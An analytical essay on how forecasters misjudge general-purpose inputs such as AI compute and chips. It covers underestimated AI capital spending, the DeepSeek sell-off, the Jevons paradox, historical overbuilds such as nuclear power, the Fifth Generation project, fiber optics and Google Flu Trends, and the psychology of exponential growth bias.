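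Higher prices can raise spending without adding any compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory grew from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. If that share rose partly because memory became more expensive, analysts underestimated the number of chips by less than they underestimated spending. But higher prices can't explain most of the error, because a dollar spent on AI chips has continued to buy more and more compute.

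The low forecasts for 2024, 2025 and 2026 all come from one boom. They show that analysts were slow to believe in it, but not that analysts usually underestimate capital spending.

### The DeepSeek sell-off

On Monday, January 27, 2025, many investors began to doubt that AI would need so many chips. Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, which cut its market value by $593 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reports that Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell 17.4%. The week before, the Chinese company DeepSeek had launched a free AI assistant, which by Monday had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

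DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had built its latest model in two months for less than $6 million. Fortune (2025) put this at 3% to 5% of the reported cost of OpenAI's next model, and noted that some experts thought the claim exaggerated or false. According to DeepSeek's technical report on the model, V3, training took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which comes to about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

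The $5.6 million was the cost of DeepSeek's final training run. The technical report explicitly leaves out earlier research and experiments, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them, so the figure doesn't include the cost of buying them. One can compare it with the cost of other companies' final training runs, but comparing it with their capital spending makes little sense, because that spending also pays for years of experiments and for answering customers' questions.

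Investors inferred that cheaper models would need less equipment. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that DeepSeek's success could mean "less demand for chips" and less need for power plants and large data centers. DeepSeek had published the cost a month earlier, but its assistant's sudden popularity probably convinced many investors that the model was good enough for the cost to matter.

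A 17% fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't mean that investors expected chip sales to fall by 17%. Suppose investors had seen no chance that Nvidia would prove to be worth only half its price, and then came to see a 34% chance. The shares should fall by 17%, even though most investors still expect the boom to continue. Some investors may also have worried about Nvidia's profit margins rather than the number of chips it would sell.

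Investors who sold because they expected companies to build fewer data centers over the next two years were wrong. According to Vanguard, capital spending grew 73% in 2025, and the four largest spenders plan a much larger total for 2026. The higher spending doesn't show that DeepSeek's efficiency increased demand, since the companies had other reasons to build.

Liang wanted more chips, even though his company, DeepSeek, was famous for needing little compute. In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* introduces to English readers, he said that money had never been the company's problem. He added that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," referring to American export controls, in a translation quoted by Dataconomy's *Why DeepSeek CEO is turning down millions in funding* (2025). In 2026 he told investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint and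 that the company planned to build large computing clusters, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasize a problem that money could help solve, but he had said much the same in 2024, when he wasn't looking for investors.

### When efficiency raises demand for compute

A more efficient method reduces the compute needed for each task, but it also makes the task cheaper, so people buy more of it. Whether total compute use rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

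Suppose a new method lets a company answer a question with a quarter of the compute, and it cuts its price to a quarter. If the elasticity is e, customers ask 4^e times as many questions. Each one needs a quarter of the compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

4^e ÷ 4 = 4^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Questions asked | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | Half as much |
| 1 | 4 times as many | Unchanged |
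| 1.5 | 8 times as many | Twice as much |

Greater efficiency therefore increases demand for compute when the elasticity is above 1. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

The calculation assumes that compute is the whole cost of an answer. Suppose instead that a task costs $1, with 50 cents going to compute and 50 cents to an employee who checks the result. The same fourfold improvement cuts the compute cost to 12.5 cents and the total to 62.5 cents. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about twice as many tasks, but each needs a quarter of the compute, so total compute falls by about half. Where companies still need a lot of human labor to use AI, more efficient models could easily reduce the demand for chips.

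Elasticity also changes over time. A bank has only so many checks to read, and once a computer reads them all, a cheaper program saves the bank money but doesn't lead it to read more checks. Demand is likely to be more elastic when a lower price makes new uses worthwhile, as happened when computers became cheap enough to use for payrolls. Customers need time to find such uses, so an efficiency gain can reduce demand at first and increase it later.

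AI developers seem to expect elastic demand. Meta says it will make Muse, its personal AI agent, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. Serving the same customers would then take far fewer chips, yet in October 2026 Meta raised the lower end of its spending plan. Some customers have also used more AI than they intended. According to Long, Uber spent a year's AI budget in one quarter while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to cut prices.

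Neither example provides an estimate of the elasticity, because models improved while their prices fell, and people would have used better models more even at the old price. To separate the two effects, someone would have to measure how customers respond when the price of an unchanged model falls. The investors who sold on January 27 may have been right that efficiency reduces the compute needed for existing uses, but they gave too little weight to growth in use.

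### Covello and Acemoglu in 2024

Analysts clearly underestimated how much companies would spend, but that doesn't mean the money was well spent. Two well-known skeptics in 2024 argued mainly about what the spending would achieve. They were Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. Nathan and Grimberg (2024) interviewed both for the bank's report *Gen AI*.

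Covello expected companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI over the next several years and asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He pointed out that the early internet was cheap and replaced expensive alternatives, so Amazon could undercut bookstores from the start. He argued that AI was expensive and would often replace low-wage work. He doubted that costs would fall far enough, partly because few companies could compete with Nvidia, and he expected rivals to copy any gains in efficiency.

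Acemoglu estimated the effect on productivity over ten years:

1. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the economy, measured by value.
2. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work.
3. On those tasks, AI would save about 27% of labor costs.
4. Allowing for labor's share of total costs, productivity would rise by about 0.66%, or 0.53% if the later tasks are harder to automate.

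Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, used a similar method and got 9.2%. He assumed that companies would eventually automate 25% of all work, and he included the value of new tasks and of workers moving to new jobs. Acemoglu left these out because he thought new tasks were possible but "not a law of nature." Acemoglu's method counts existing work, much as Hartree counted existing calculations, though Acemoglu explained his choice.

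Acemoglu also underrated how quickly AI would improve. He doubted that more data and chips would speed up progress. He also challenged the idea that doubling both would double a model's abilities, but published scaling laws did not predict that it would. He thought AI might revolutionize science in 20 to 30 years, but within two years it was solving famous open problems in mathematics.

Acemoglu's economic forecast could still be right, because it runs until 2034. A gain of 0.53% over ten years is about 0.05% a year, far too small to detect in national statistics. Long cites a survey in which workers estimated that AI had already raised their productivity by 2.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Even halved to allow for labor's share of costs, that is about twice the gain he expected in a decade. But people can overestimate the time they save, and they don't always use it to produce more.

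In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), Covello admitted that consumers had adopted AI much faster than he expected and that the technology had made "incredible progress." He had predicted that cloud companies would cut their spending if their shares lagged the market for long. The shares did lag, but the companies spent more. He thinks they fear that a competitor will work out how to profit from AI first.

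He was right about who would earn money first. In 2024 he advised investors to buy shares in the companies that supply the equipment, especially chipmakers, and those shares beat the market while most of the cloud companies' shares did not. Although he was skeptical about AI, he made a good forecast about demand for its main input. He was wrong to expect poor returns to limit the spending sooner.

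### Whether the spending will pay off

Covello is at least as skeptical about returns as he was in 2024. He says that many companies lose more money on AI than they did two years ago. He also says that chipmakers are thriving at their customers' expense, something he never saw in 16 years of covering the industry. In 2024 he gave the technology 18 months to two years to prove itself. In 2026 he suggested waiting another two years, and optimists can extend their deadlines just as easily.

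Covello's own test is whether the companies that buy AI make or save money with it. The results so far are weak. According to Long, about 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity on their earnings calls in early 2026, but only 11% gave a figure for a particular use and 2% gave one for profits.

Zhao describes Goldman's estimate of how much revenue the cloud companies need. Goldman expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX to spend a total of $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. To earn a 15% return, they would need about $470 billion of revenue a year from 2028 to 2030. About $276 billion of that would cover depreciation of the equipment, $164 billion would be operating profit before tax, and the rest would pay running costs. They would need roughly $300 billion a year just to break even.

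This estimate depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. Goldman assumes the $1.21 trillion of computing equipment lasts five years, which works out to $242 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $403 billion, and the companies need about a third more revenue to make the same profit.

In mid-2026, customers had committed to buy about $1.69 trillion of services from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 152% more than a year earlier. That is well above the roughly $1 trillion these three would need from 2028 to 2030. But much of the committed spending comes from a few AI developers, which depend on new investment to pay their bills. If investors lose confidence in AI, some of these commitments could disappear just when the cloud companies need them.

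Morgan Stanley is more optimistic than Covello and estimates returns of 25% to 50%, assuming that companies can keep charging roughly current prices for computing. Zhao reports that those prices have already come under pressure, so the efficiency gains that make AI more useful could also make the data centers less profitable.

Investors have become less patient with spending on AI data centers. The combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% in a day, although revenue at its cloud business had more than doubled. Investors were reacting to slow growth in its search business as well as to its data center spending. Microsoft's shares rose the same week after its cloud revenue grew 48%.

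Data center customers could benefit from AI even if the owners earn poor returns. George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute and is much more optimistic about AI than Covello, worries that competition will pass most of the gains to consumers. He expects total spending on AI infrastructure to reach $7–8 trillion, and thinks AI would have to create new products and services to repay it, because taking over existing businesses' profits won't be enough.

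## Cases in which general-purpose inputs were overrated

Most of the inputs discussed so far turned out to matter, which is largely why people still write about them. A list of such inputs can't show that people usually underrate general-purpose inputs, because it leaves out the ones that disappointed.

Suppose forecasters give each of 20 new inputs a 25% chance of becoming important, and five of them do. The forecasters were exactly right about the odds. But a historian who studies only the five successes may see the 25% forecasts and conclude that the forecasters underrated all five. Someone who studies only the 15 failures could accuse the same forecasters of being gullible.

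### A category defined by success

Economists' lists of general-purpose technologies have the same problem, because a technology has to spread widely to qualify. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey say in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the electronic computer clearly didn't belong in the category in 1950 but clearly did by 1990. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread, so they aren't on the list. Anyone who uses the list to test whether people underrate such technologies therefore leaves out fuel cells.

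The economic historian Alexander Field questioned the concept of a general-purpose technology in 2008 and again in 2011. He doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and computers had enough in common to justify a single category. He also pointed out that having many uses doesn't make an invention important. The felt-tipped pen has many uses but made little difference to productivity, while the cotton gin arguably made a large difference with only one. Bekar and colleagues reply that their definition excludes the pen because it has close substitutes.

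Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* summarizes Field's other complaint, that the criteria are harder to apply than they look. Researchers have since added the water wheel, the factory system and even chemical engineering to the list. Vague criteria make hindsight more of a problem, because a historian can stretch them to fit whatever succeeded.

The remedy is to look for inputs that fell short of high expectations. Four well-known examples are nuclear electricity, Japan's Fifth Generation computers, the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s and Google Flu Trends. These examples are also hand-picked, so they can show how overrating happens but not how common it is.

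### Nuclear electricity

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. Supporters of nuclear power later argued that he was hinting at fusion, which the commission was studying in secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase, finds no evidence for this in his papers. When reporters asked him a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he said such cheap power might be "close at hand." A year later he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

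Electric companies disliked the phrase from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth," because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for $20 of a $100 bill, free fuel still leaves $80 to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. William Laurence, a science reporter for the *New York Times*, overlooked these other costs when he predicted that nuclear fuel would become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete. Even if he had been right about fuel, his forecast would have been a poor guide to the price of electricity.

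Strauss overestimated how much electricity a given amount of money would buy from nuclear power, and he was also wrong about the timing. He was right that it would be useful, since reactors now supply nearly a fifth of American electricity. But a reactor's electricity runs the same appliances as a coal plant's, so nuclear power offered customers few new uses and had to compete mainly on cost.

This case is weaker evidence of expert error than its fame suggests. Strauss told his audience that he was making a personal prediction, and the commission's own economic studies were more cautious. A former commissioner, James Ramey, later said, "Nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously." Critics of nuclear power have cited the phrase as an example of a bad forecast, much as other people cite Watson's supposed forecast of five computers.

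### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The Fifth Generation project is a better example, because Japan's government and leading computer companies acted on the forecast. In 1982 Japan announced a ten-year effort to build what the Los Angeles Times (1989) described as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The announcement frightened American companies into forming a research consortium. It also helped persuade the Pentagon to start a large program whose projects included self-driving tanks.

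The Japanese design combined parallel processing, in which many processors work at once, with logic programming, in which people give the computer facts and rules and it works out what follows. A programmer might enter the facts that Hana is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother. To find Yui's grandmother, the computer finds the rule about grandmothers, looks up Yui's parent, Ken, and then looks up Ken's mother, Hana. When several rules might apply, different processors can try them at the same time, so a machine with more processors can make more deductions per second.

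Making more deductions per second doesn't provide the facts and rules that deduction needs, and writing down everything a person needs to know to hold a conversation is an enormous job. Meanwhile, IBM's speech group was getting much of the information it needed by counting words in text.

By 1992 the project had missed many of its goals. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, by Watkins, reprints a *New York Times* story from that June, which reported that Japan's computer industry didn't want much of the technology and that the government was offering the software free to anyone, even foreigners. The approach had seemed sensible in 1982, but the industry had since gone in another direction. Ordinary computers had also become much cheaper, so customers had less reason to buy a specialized machine.

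The Fifth Generation planners overrated one kind of computing and expected artificial intelligence too soon. They may also have been short of money. The Los Angeles Times described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort, but *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54 billion, or about $417 million. The failure is weak evidence about the value of computing power in general. Sutton could even cite it as support for his bitter lesson, because the project tied its computing power to a human theory of reasoning.

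The project did produce something of value. According to the *Times* story, it trained hundreds of engineers, and perhaps thousands. Tokyo Weekender reports 382 patents and 100 free software packages, and cites a committee's conclusion that the project greatly advanced parallel processing. AI training now depends on parallel processing but mostly runs on chips descended from graphics hardware, so it's hard to know how much the project contributed.

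### The fiber-optic overbuild

In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce report repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest internet providers, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Telephone and internet companies were then laying huge amounts of optical fiber to handle the traffic they expected.

In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed that a similar claim, that traffic was doubling every three months, was absurd for anything longer than a brief period. American long-distance internet links carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of doubling every three months would have multiplied this by nearly 17 million. Even spread over 500 million users, that would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second per user, around the clock. Most users still had modems limited to 28,000 bits per second,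 and they were typically online for less than an hour a day.

The claim had once been true. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, estimates that monthly traffic rose from 16.3 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 3.7 months. It then went back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. His estimates are rough because most providers kept their figures secret, but even RHK, a consulting firm with a higher estimate, thought traffic was only tripling each year.

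Some people also mistakenly applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet used only a tenth of that network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. The table starts from Odlyzko's figures for that year and projects each kind of traffic forward four years, holding its growth rate constant.

| Traffic | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
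|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.73 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.99 |

Total demand should therefore have grown about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate of the actual growth. Over the same four years, capacity grew about 500-fold. Companies increased the total length of fiber fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colors of light through one strand multiplied the capacity of each strand by 100. They would have had far too much capacity even without laying new fiber.

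If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in those four years, and total demand would have grown about 2,500-fold. Even 500 times the capacity would have been too little. Building so much fiber was a reasonable response to a claim that hardly anyone had checked. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic.

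Some investors believed that capacity would create its own demand, as the telecom analyst Jack Grubman had claimed. Odlyzko had some evidence against this from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, which tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States at the end of 1998. Traffic briefly grew a little faster, then returned to its usual pace, which averaged 88% a year from 1996 to 2001. Extra capacity can still encourage new uses over many years, but builders who had borrowed money needed customers sooner.

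A company could forecast demand correctly and still fail because others overestimated it. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) recalls that Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, planned for demand to double each year, which it did. The company assumed that competitors would struggle to get cable ships, permits and the special fiber, but others that expected much faster growth built cables too. This overbuilding contributed to Global Crossing's failure, as did the company's expansion on land.

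Investors were right that the internet would be important, but they overestimated traffic and expected it much too soon. At the growth rates in the table, total demand would have taken until about 2010 to rise 500-fold. By then much of the fiber was out of date. Odlyzko says he lacks hard data, but his impression is that companies never used much of it because better fiber came along. They did use some of the empty conduits, the pipes that hold fiber underground. Companies often laid four conduits and put fiber in only one, so they could pull newer fiber through the others without digging again.

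### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived about two weeks late, so an instant estimate could have been very useful. Enthusiasts often cited the service as an example of what large datasets could do.

In February 2013, Google Flu Trends was estimating more than twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the CDC. David Lazer and three co-authors reported in 2014 that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate.

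Lazer and his co-authors traced part of the problem with Google Flu Trends to the way Google chose its search terms. Google's engineers compared 50 million terms with only 1,152 official measurements of flu and kept the terms that matched best. If an unrelated term has a one-in-a-million chance of matching that well, about 50 will match by luck. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which has nothing to do with flu but is also played in winter. Lazer and his co-authors called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector." It completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual flu season.

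Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting additional searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes probably led healthy people to search for flu more often, and the model would have counted these searches as signs of illness.

Google overestimated how much it could learn about flu from its search data. It had an enormous number of search terms but very few measurements of flu, and adding terms only made it easier to find ones that matched the flu data by chance. In Banko and Brill's experiment with commonly confused words, by contrast, every additional sentence came with a correct answer, so more text provided more to learn from.

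The searches were still useful when combined with official data. The average error, in percentage points of all doctor visits, was 0.49 for Google Flu Trends and 0.31 for a projection from older CDC figures. A model that combined the two had an error of 0.23, about a quarter less than the CDC projection alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) added in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that the problems weren't inherent to large datasets.

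### Do scaling laws show poor returns?

The philosopher Toby Ord has made a similar criticism of compute, the main input to AI. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that the scaling laws, which led companies to spend so much on compute, show extremely poor returns. Under the basic scaling law, with exponent b, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/b) to halve the error. The table shows this multiple for Kaplan's exponent and for the lowest and highest of the later ones. The later exponents apply only to the part of the error above the minimum possible for any model.

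| Exponent b | Compute needed to halve the error | Time needed if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times as much | 8.6 years |
| 0.093 | about 1,700 times as much | 4.6 years |
| 0.154 | about 90 times as much | 2.8 years |

At the lowest exponent, and with no change in the price of compute, a developer who had spent $1,000 on training would have to spend about $1 billion to halve the error. Ord notes that computer scientists would normally take such a steep rise in cost as a sign that a method doesn't scale. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given error but leave the slope as shallow as before. This isn't always true, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so at least one new method made the slope steeper.

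A small fall in a model's error can bring a large gain in ability, partly because researchers measure error on a logarithmic scale. The penalty for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. An average penalty of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−6), or about 1 in 400, and an average penalty of 3 to about 1 in 20. Halving the penalty from 6 to 3 therefore makes the correct token about 20 times as probable. These gains multiply across the tokens in a text. If the average penalty falls by only 5%, from 2.0 to 1.9, the model gives a passage of 100 tokens e^10, or about 22,000, times the probability it gave before.

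These numbers measure how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. OpenAI's successive models are better evidence of usefulness. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, each increase would have reduced the error by only 19%, yet Ord agrees that both brought a very noticeable improvement. Sinha and colleagues also showed that greater accuracy at each step of a task lets models complete much longer tasks.

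Ord thinks the early supporters of scaling saw that companies could afford thousands of times more compute and that the results might be worth far more than the cost, so he doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. Ten times the compute lowers a model's error by only 11%, but the investment has increasing returns if the better model can do 20 times as much valuable work, and diminishing returns if it can do only twice as much. The scaling law is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to settle the doubts that Covello and others have about the spending.

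### What separates the successes from the disappointments

Costs kept falling for most of the inputs that succeeded. Computing power became cheaper for decades, the price of electricity for American factories fell in the years before the productivity surge, and the web made text almost free to collect. American nuclear reactors, by contrast, became much more expensive to build in the 1970s. But falling costs alone don't guarantee that an input will succeed. The cost of fiber fell faster than almost anyone needed, which made the surplus worse.

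The cases differ more clearly in whether anyone had shown that results improved with more of the input. Thompson did this for chess by changing only how far ahead Belle looked, Banko and Brill did it for text, and Kaplan and colleagues did it for compute. The Fifth Generation project could count deductions per second, but more deductions didn't produce a machine that could hold a conversation. Google could keep adding search terms without learning more about flu. Even when measurements like Thompson's show that an input works, they can't show how much of it people will want, which the fiber builders misjudged.

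The remaining difference is whether everything else the input depended on was in place. Most internet users in 2000 couldn't have used much of the new fiber because they had slow modems. This test is hard to apply at the time because observers can't tell whether a missing requirement will arrive soon or never. ImageNet would have failed both this test and the previous one in 2011, a year before AlexNet showed the dataset's value.

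These three tests would have helped with most of the cases, but they come from those same cases, so some of their success is hindsight. A proper trial would apply them to inputs chosen without regard to how they turned out.

### How to draw a fair sample of past claims

A fair sample has to start from a list made before the results were known. The consulting firm Gartner has regularly published a chart of emerging technologies since the 1990s, and a researcher could take every general-purpose input on it in certain years. Such a list favors technologies people are already excited about, so it would probably contain too many overrated inputs and miss those that everyone ignored. To balance it, the researcher could add every fuel, material and type of equipment in an old industrial census, and then search publications from the time for forecasts about each input.

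The researcher should keep every forecast that is specific enough to check. People who don't know the results should decide whether each forecast is about quantity, timing, breadth or yield, because someone who knows that an input succeeded may read a vague remark as a failed prediction.

For numerical claims, the researcher should compare the forecast and the result as a ratio. IBM's sales forecast for the 650 was about 40 times too low. A forecast at the end of 1997 that internet traffic would double every 100 days for four years would have been about 1,500 times too high. A simple count would treat these as one error in each direction and hide the difference in size.

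Forecasts about the same boom should count as one case, or close to it. At least 15 of 20 independent forecasts would have to err in the same direction before chance became an unlikely explanation. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

No study in this field has done all of this. Schnaars and Carvalho came fairly close for early computers. The 2022 forecasting tournament also set its questions in advance, and its participants underestimated AI but overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture.

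## Why the misjudgments occur: habits of thought and incentives

No one has measured how often people underrate general-purpose inputs, but many individual mistakes are well documented, and people have proposed many explanations for them. Some explanations concern habits of thought, such as trouble picturing exponential growth, and others concern incentives, such as a researcher's need to publish new ideas. An explanation is convincing if outside evidence shows that people think or act the way it describes, and if the forecasters' own words show that they did so in the case at hand. Few explanations meet both conditions.

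### Misjudging exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much a quantity will grow when it multiplies by a steady factor. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria measured it in 1975 by showing people a few years of a growing series and asking them to extend it by intuition. A typical series in this research was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct value five years after the last one is about 22,000.

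Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarize the 1975 result with a simple model. If the true series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the growth rate they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. Perfect forecasts would need both to equal 1. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, the forecast for the series above is about 400, less than 2% of the right answer. From a graph it is about 180.

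Seeing more data points doesn't improve people's forecasts of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same rise split into three, five or seven numbers. The students who saw seven gave forecasts about a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had expected this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighboring numbers, which shrink when the same rise is split into more numbers.

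People are much better at projecting falling series than rising ones. It is fairly easy to believe that the yearly series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403 will reach 3 in another five years, though this is the same growth in reverse. In Timmers and Wagenaar's experiment with falling series, the best quarter of the students gave roughly the right answers. The falling price of a computation may therefore be easier to project than the rising number of computations a dollar buys.

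The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman looked for the bias in household finance. Their data include the 1983 Survey of Consumer Finances, which asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and repaying the dealer in 12 monthly installments, then to estimate the total they would pay and the interest rate it implied. The most common total was $1,200. That total implies an annual rate of about 35%, rather than the apparent 20%, because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and on average owes only a little more than half of the $1,000.

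In *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), Stango and Zinman found that more than 98% of respondents in a sample of 4,103 households gave too low a rate, with a median error of 25 percentage points and a mean of 38. Some had divided the interest by the loan, as in the 20% above. But in an earlier draft, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, 3,066 people gave an even lower rate than this method gives, and only 240 gave a higher one. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), also by Stango and Zinman, reports that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after adjusting for many other differences between households.

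The furniture question is a less direct test than extending a series. Stango and Zinman prove that someone who underestimates compounding will also underestimate the interest rate, but other mistakes could produce the same answer. They also warn that the size of the error is hard to interpret. The totals people gave implied an average rate of 57%, when the typical one-year loan cost about 19%, and many people probably just named a market rate they knew.

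Later studies found the bias in other groups, though its size varies a lot with the task. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, estimated that about a third of a representative American sample ignored compounding altogether. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020 and underestimated the growth by 46% on average, a much smaller error than the experiments with number series would suggest.

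Training in mathematics does not fully prevent these errors. A colleague of Stango and Zinman gave the furniture question to 37 finance students who had just studied discounting, and all of them gave too low a rate. Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people were also overconfident about such questions, even when they could use a spreadsheet.

People who forecast compute usually have more than intuition to go on. AI researchers tend to plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant percentage rate appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, volunteers badly underestimated epidemic curves on an ordinary scale but came much closer on a logarithmic one. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament projected OpenAI's trend correctly and still rejected it, so trouble with compounding doesn't explain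 the team's low forecast.

A low forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster can't picture compounding, because someone with good reasons to expect a slowdown may give the same forecast. The experimenters avoided this problem by telling people to assume that growth would continue, but real forecasters can't assume that.

### Holding the input fixed and counting only known uses

People often judge a method by the amount of data or computing power available to them at the time. Yorick Wilks did this with statistical translation in 1993, and so did the tournament teams that started from the cost of current projects. Richard Sutton thinks most AI researchers do it.

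There is good evidence that people stay too close to whatever number they start from. Timmers and Wagenaar cite an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 quickly. People came closer to the answer, 40,320, when the large numbers came first than when the same product began with 1 × 2 × 3. They seem to have worked out the first few steps and then adjusted too little for the rest. A forecaster who starts from this year's budget could make the same mistake without believing anything false about the trend.

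The habit of treating an input as fixed is often harmless because the input does stay about the same for years, as computing power did for a typical AI program before 1990. It leads to misjudgments when supply starts to grow quickly, and people who learned the habit in the earlier period have little warning of the change.

Counting only known uses is a separate mistake, since someone can expect computers to become far cheaper and still think the country needs only one. Paul Ceruzzi used this mistake to explain the low estimates in the 1940s of how many computers would be needed. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar mistake in a task that involved no growth. They gave people lists of reasons why a car might not start, and left several major causes off some of the lists. People who saw the shorter lists gave more weight to "all other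 problems," but far too little to account for the missing causes. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

The cases are also direct evidence of this habit. Sir Charles Darwin thought one computer could serve the whole country, manufacturers judged electric motors by the coal they saved, and the tournament teams expected cheaper chips to lower training costs.

Leaving out unknown uses can only make a demand estimate too low, whereas most forecasting mistakes can go either way. This omission should therefore matter most for inputs that lead people to invent new uses. That fits the difference between computers and nuclear power, which had few unknown uses for Lewis Strauss to overlook. Forecasters can still overestimate demand by exaggerating known uses, as the fiber companies did with internet traffic.

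### Expecting fast growth to stop

Several of the low forecasts came from people who knew how fast the input was growing but expected the growth to slow. Analysts expected slower growth in cloud companies' spending in 2025, and several teams in the 2022 tournament expected the same for training costs. Benjamin Todd took a milder version of this view when he chose a midpoint between two trends.

Expecting a slowdown is usually sensible. Nothing grows fivefold a year for very long, and an unusually good year is partly luck, which may not recur. Growth in internet traffic did slow after 1996, and any fiber company that had expected this would have saved a lot of money.

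The forecasters' mistake, where they made one, was about timing. A forecaster can easily identify a limit on growth, but has to calculate how soon it will matter. Someone who knows only that the growth can't last has no reason to predict that it will stop next year rather than the year after. Suppose a training run costs $50 million and the largest companies could afford $50 billion. If the cost grew 2.4-fold a year, it would reach that limit in about eight years. If it grew tenfold a year, it would take three.

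There is less outside evidence for this habit than for exponential growth bias. The experiments with number series don't test it, and most cases of people expecting a slowdown too early come from one boom. If AI spending falls sharply in 2027, analysts' forecasts for that year may turn out to be right.

### Crediting the visible last step

People may also underrate an input because they credit whatever came last or stood out most. In a familiar example from philosophy, a fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people usually say the match caused it because oxygen is always there. Electricity and computing power are similarly easy to overlook when every competitor has them.

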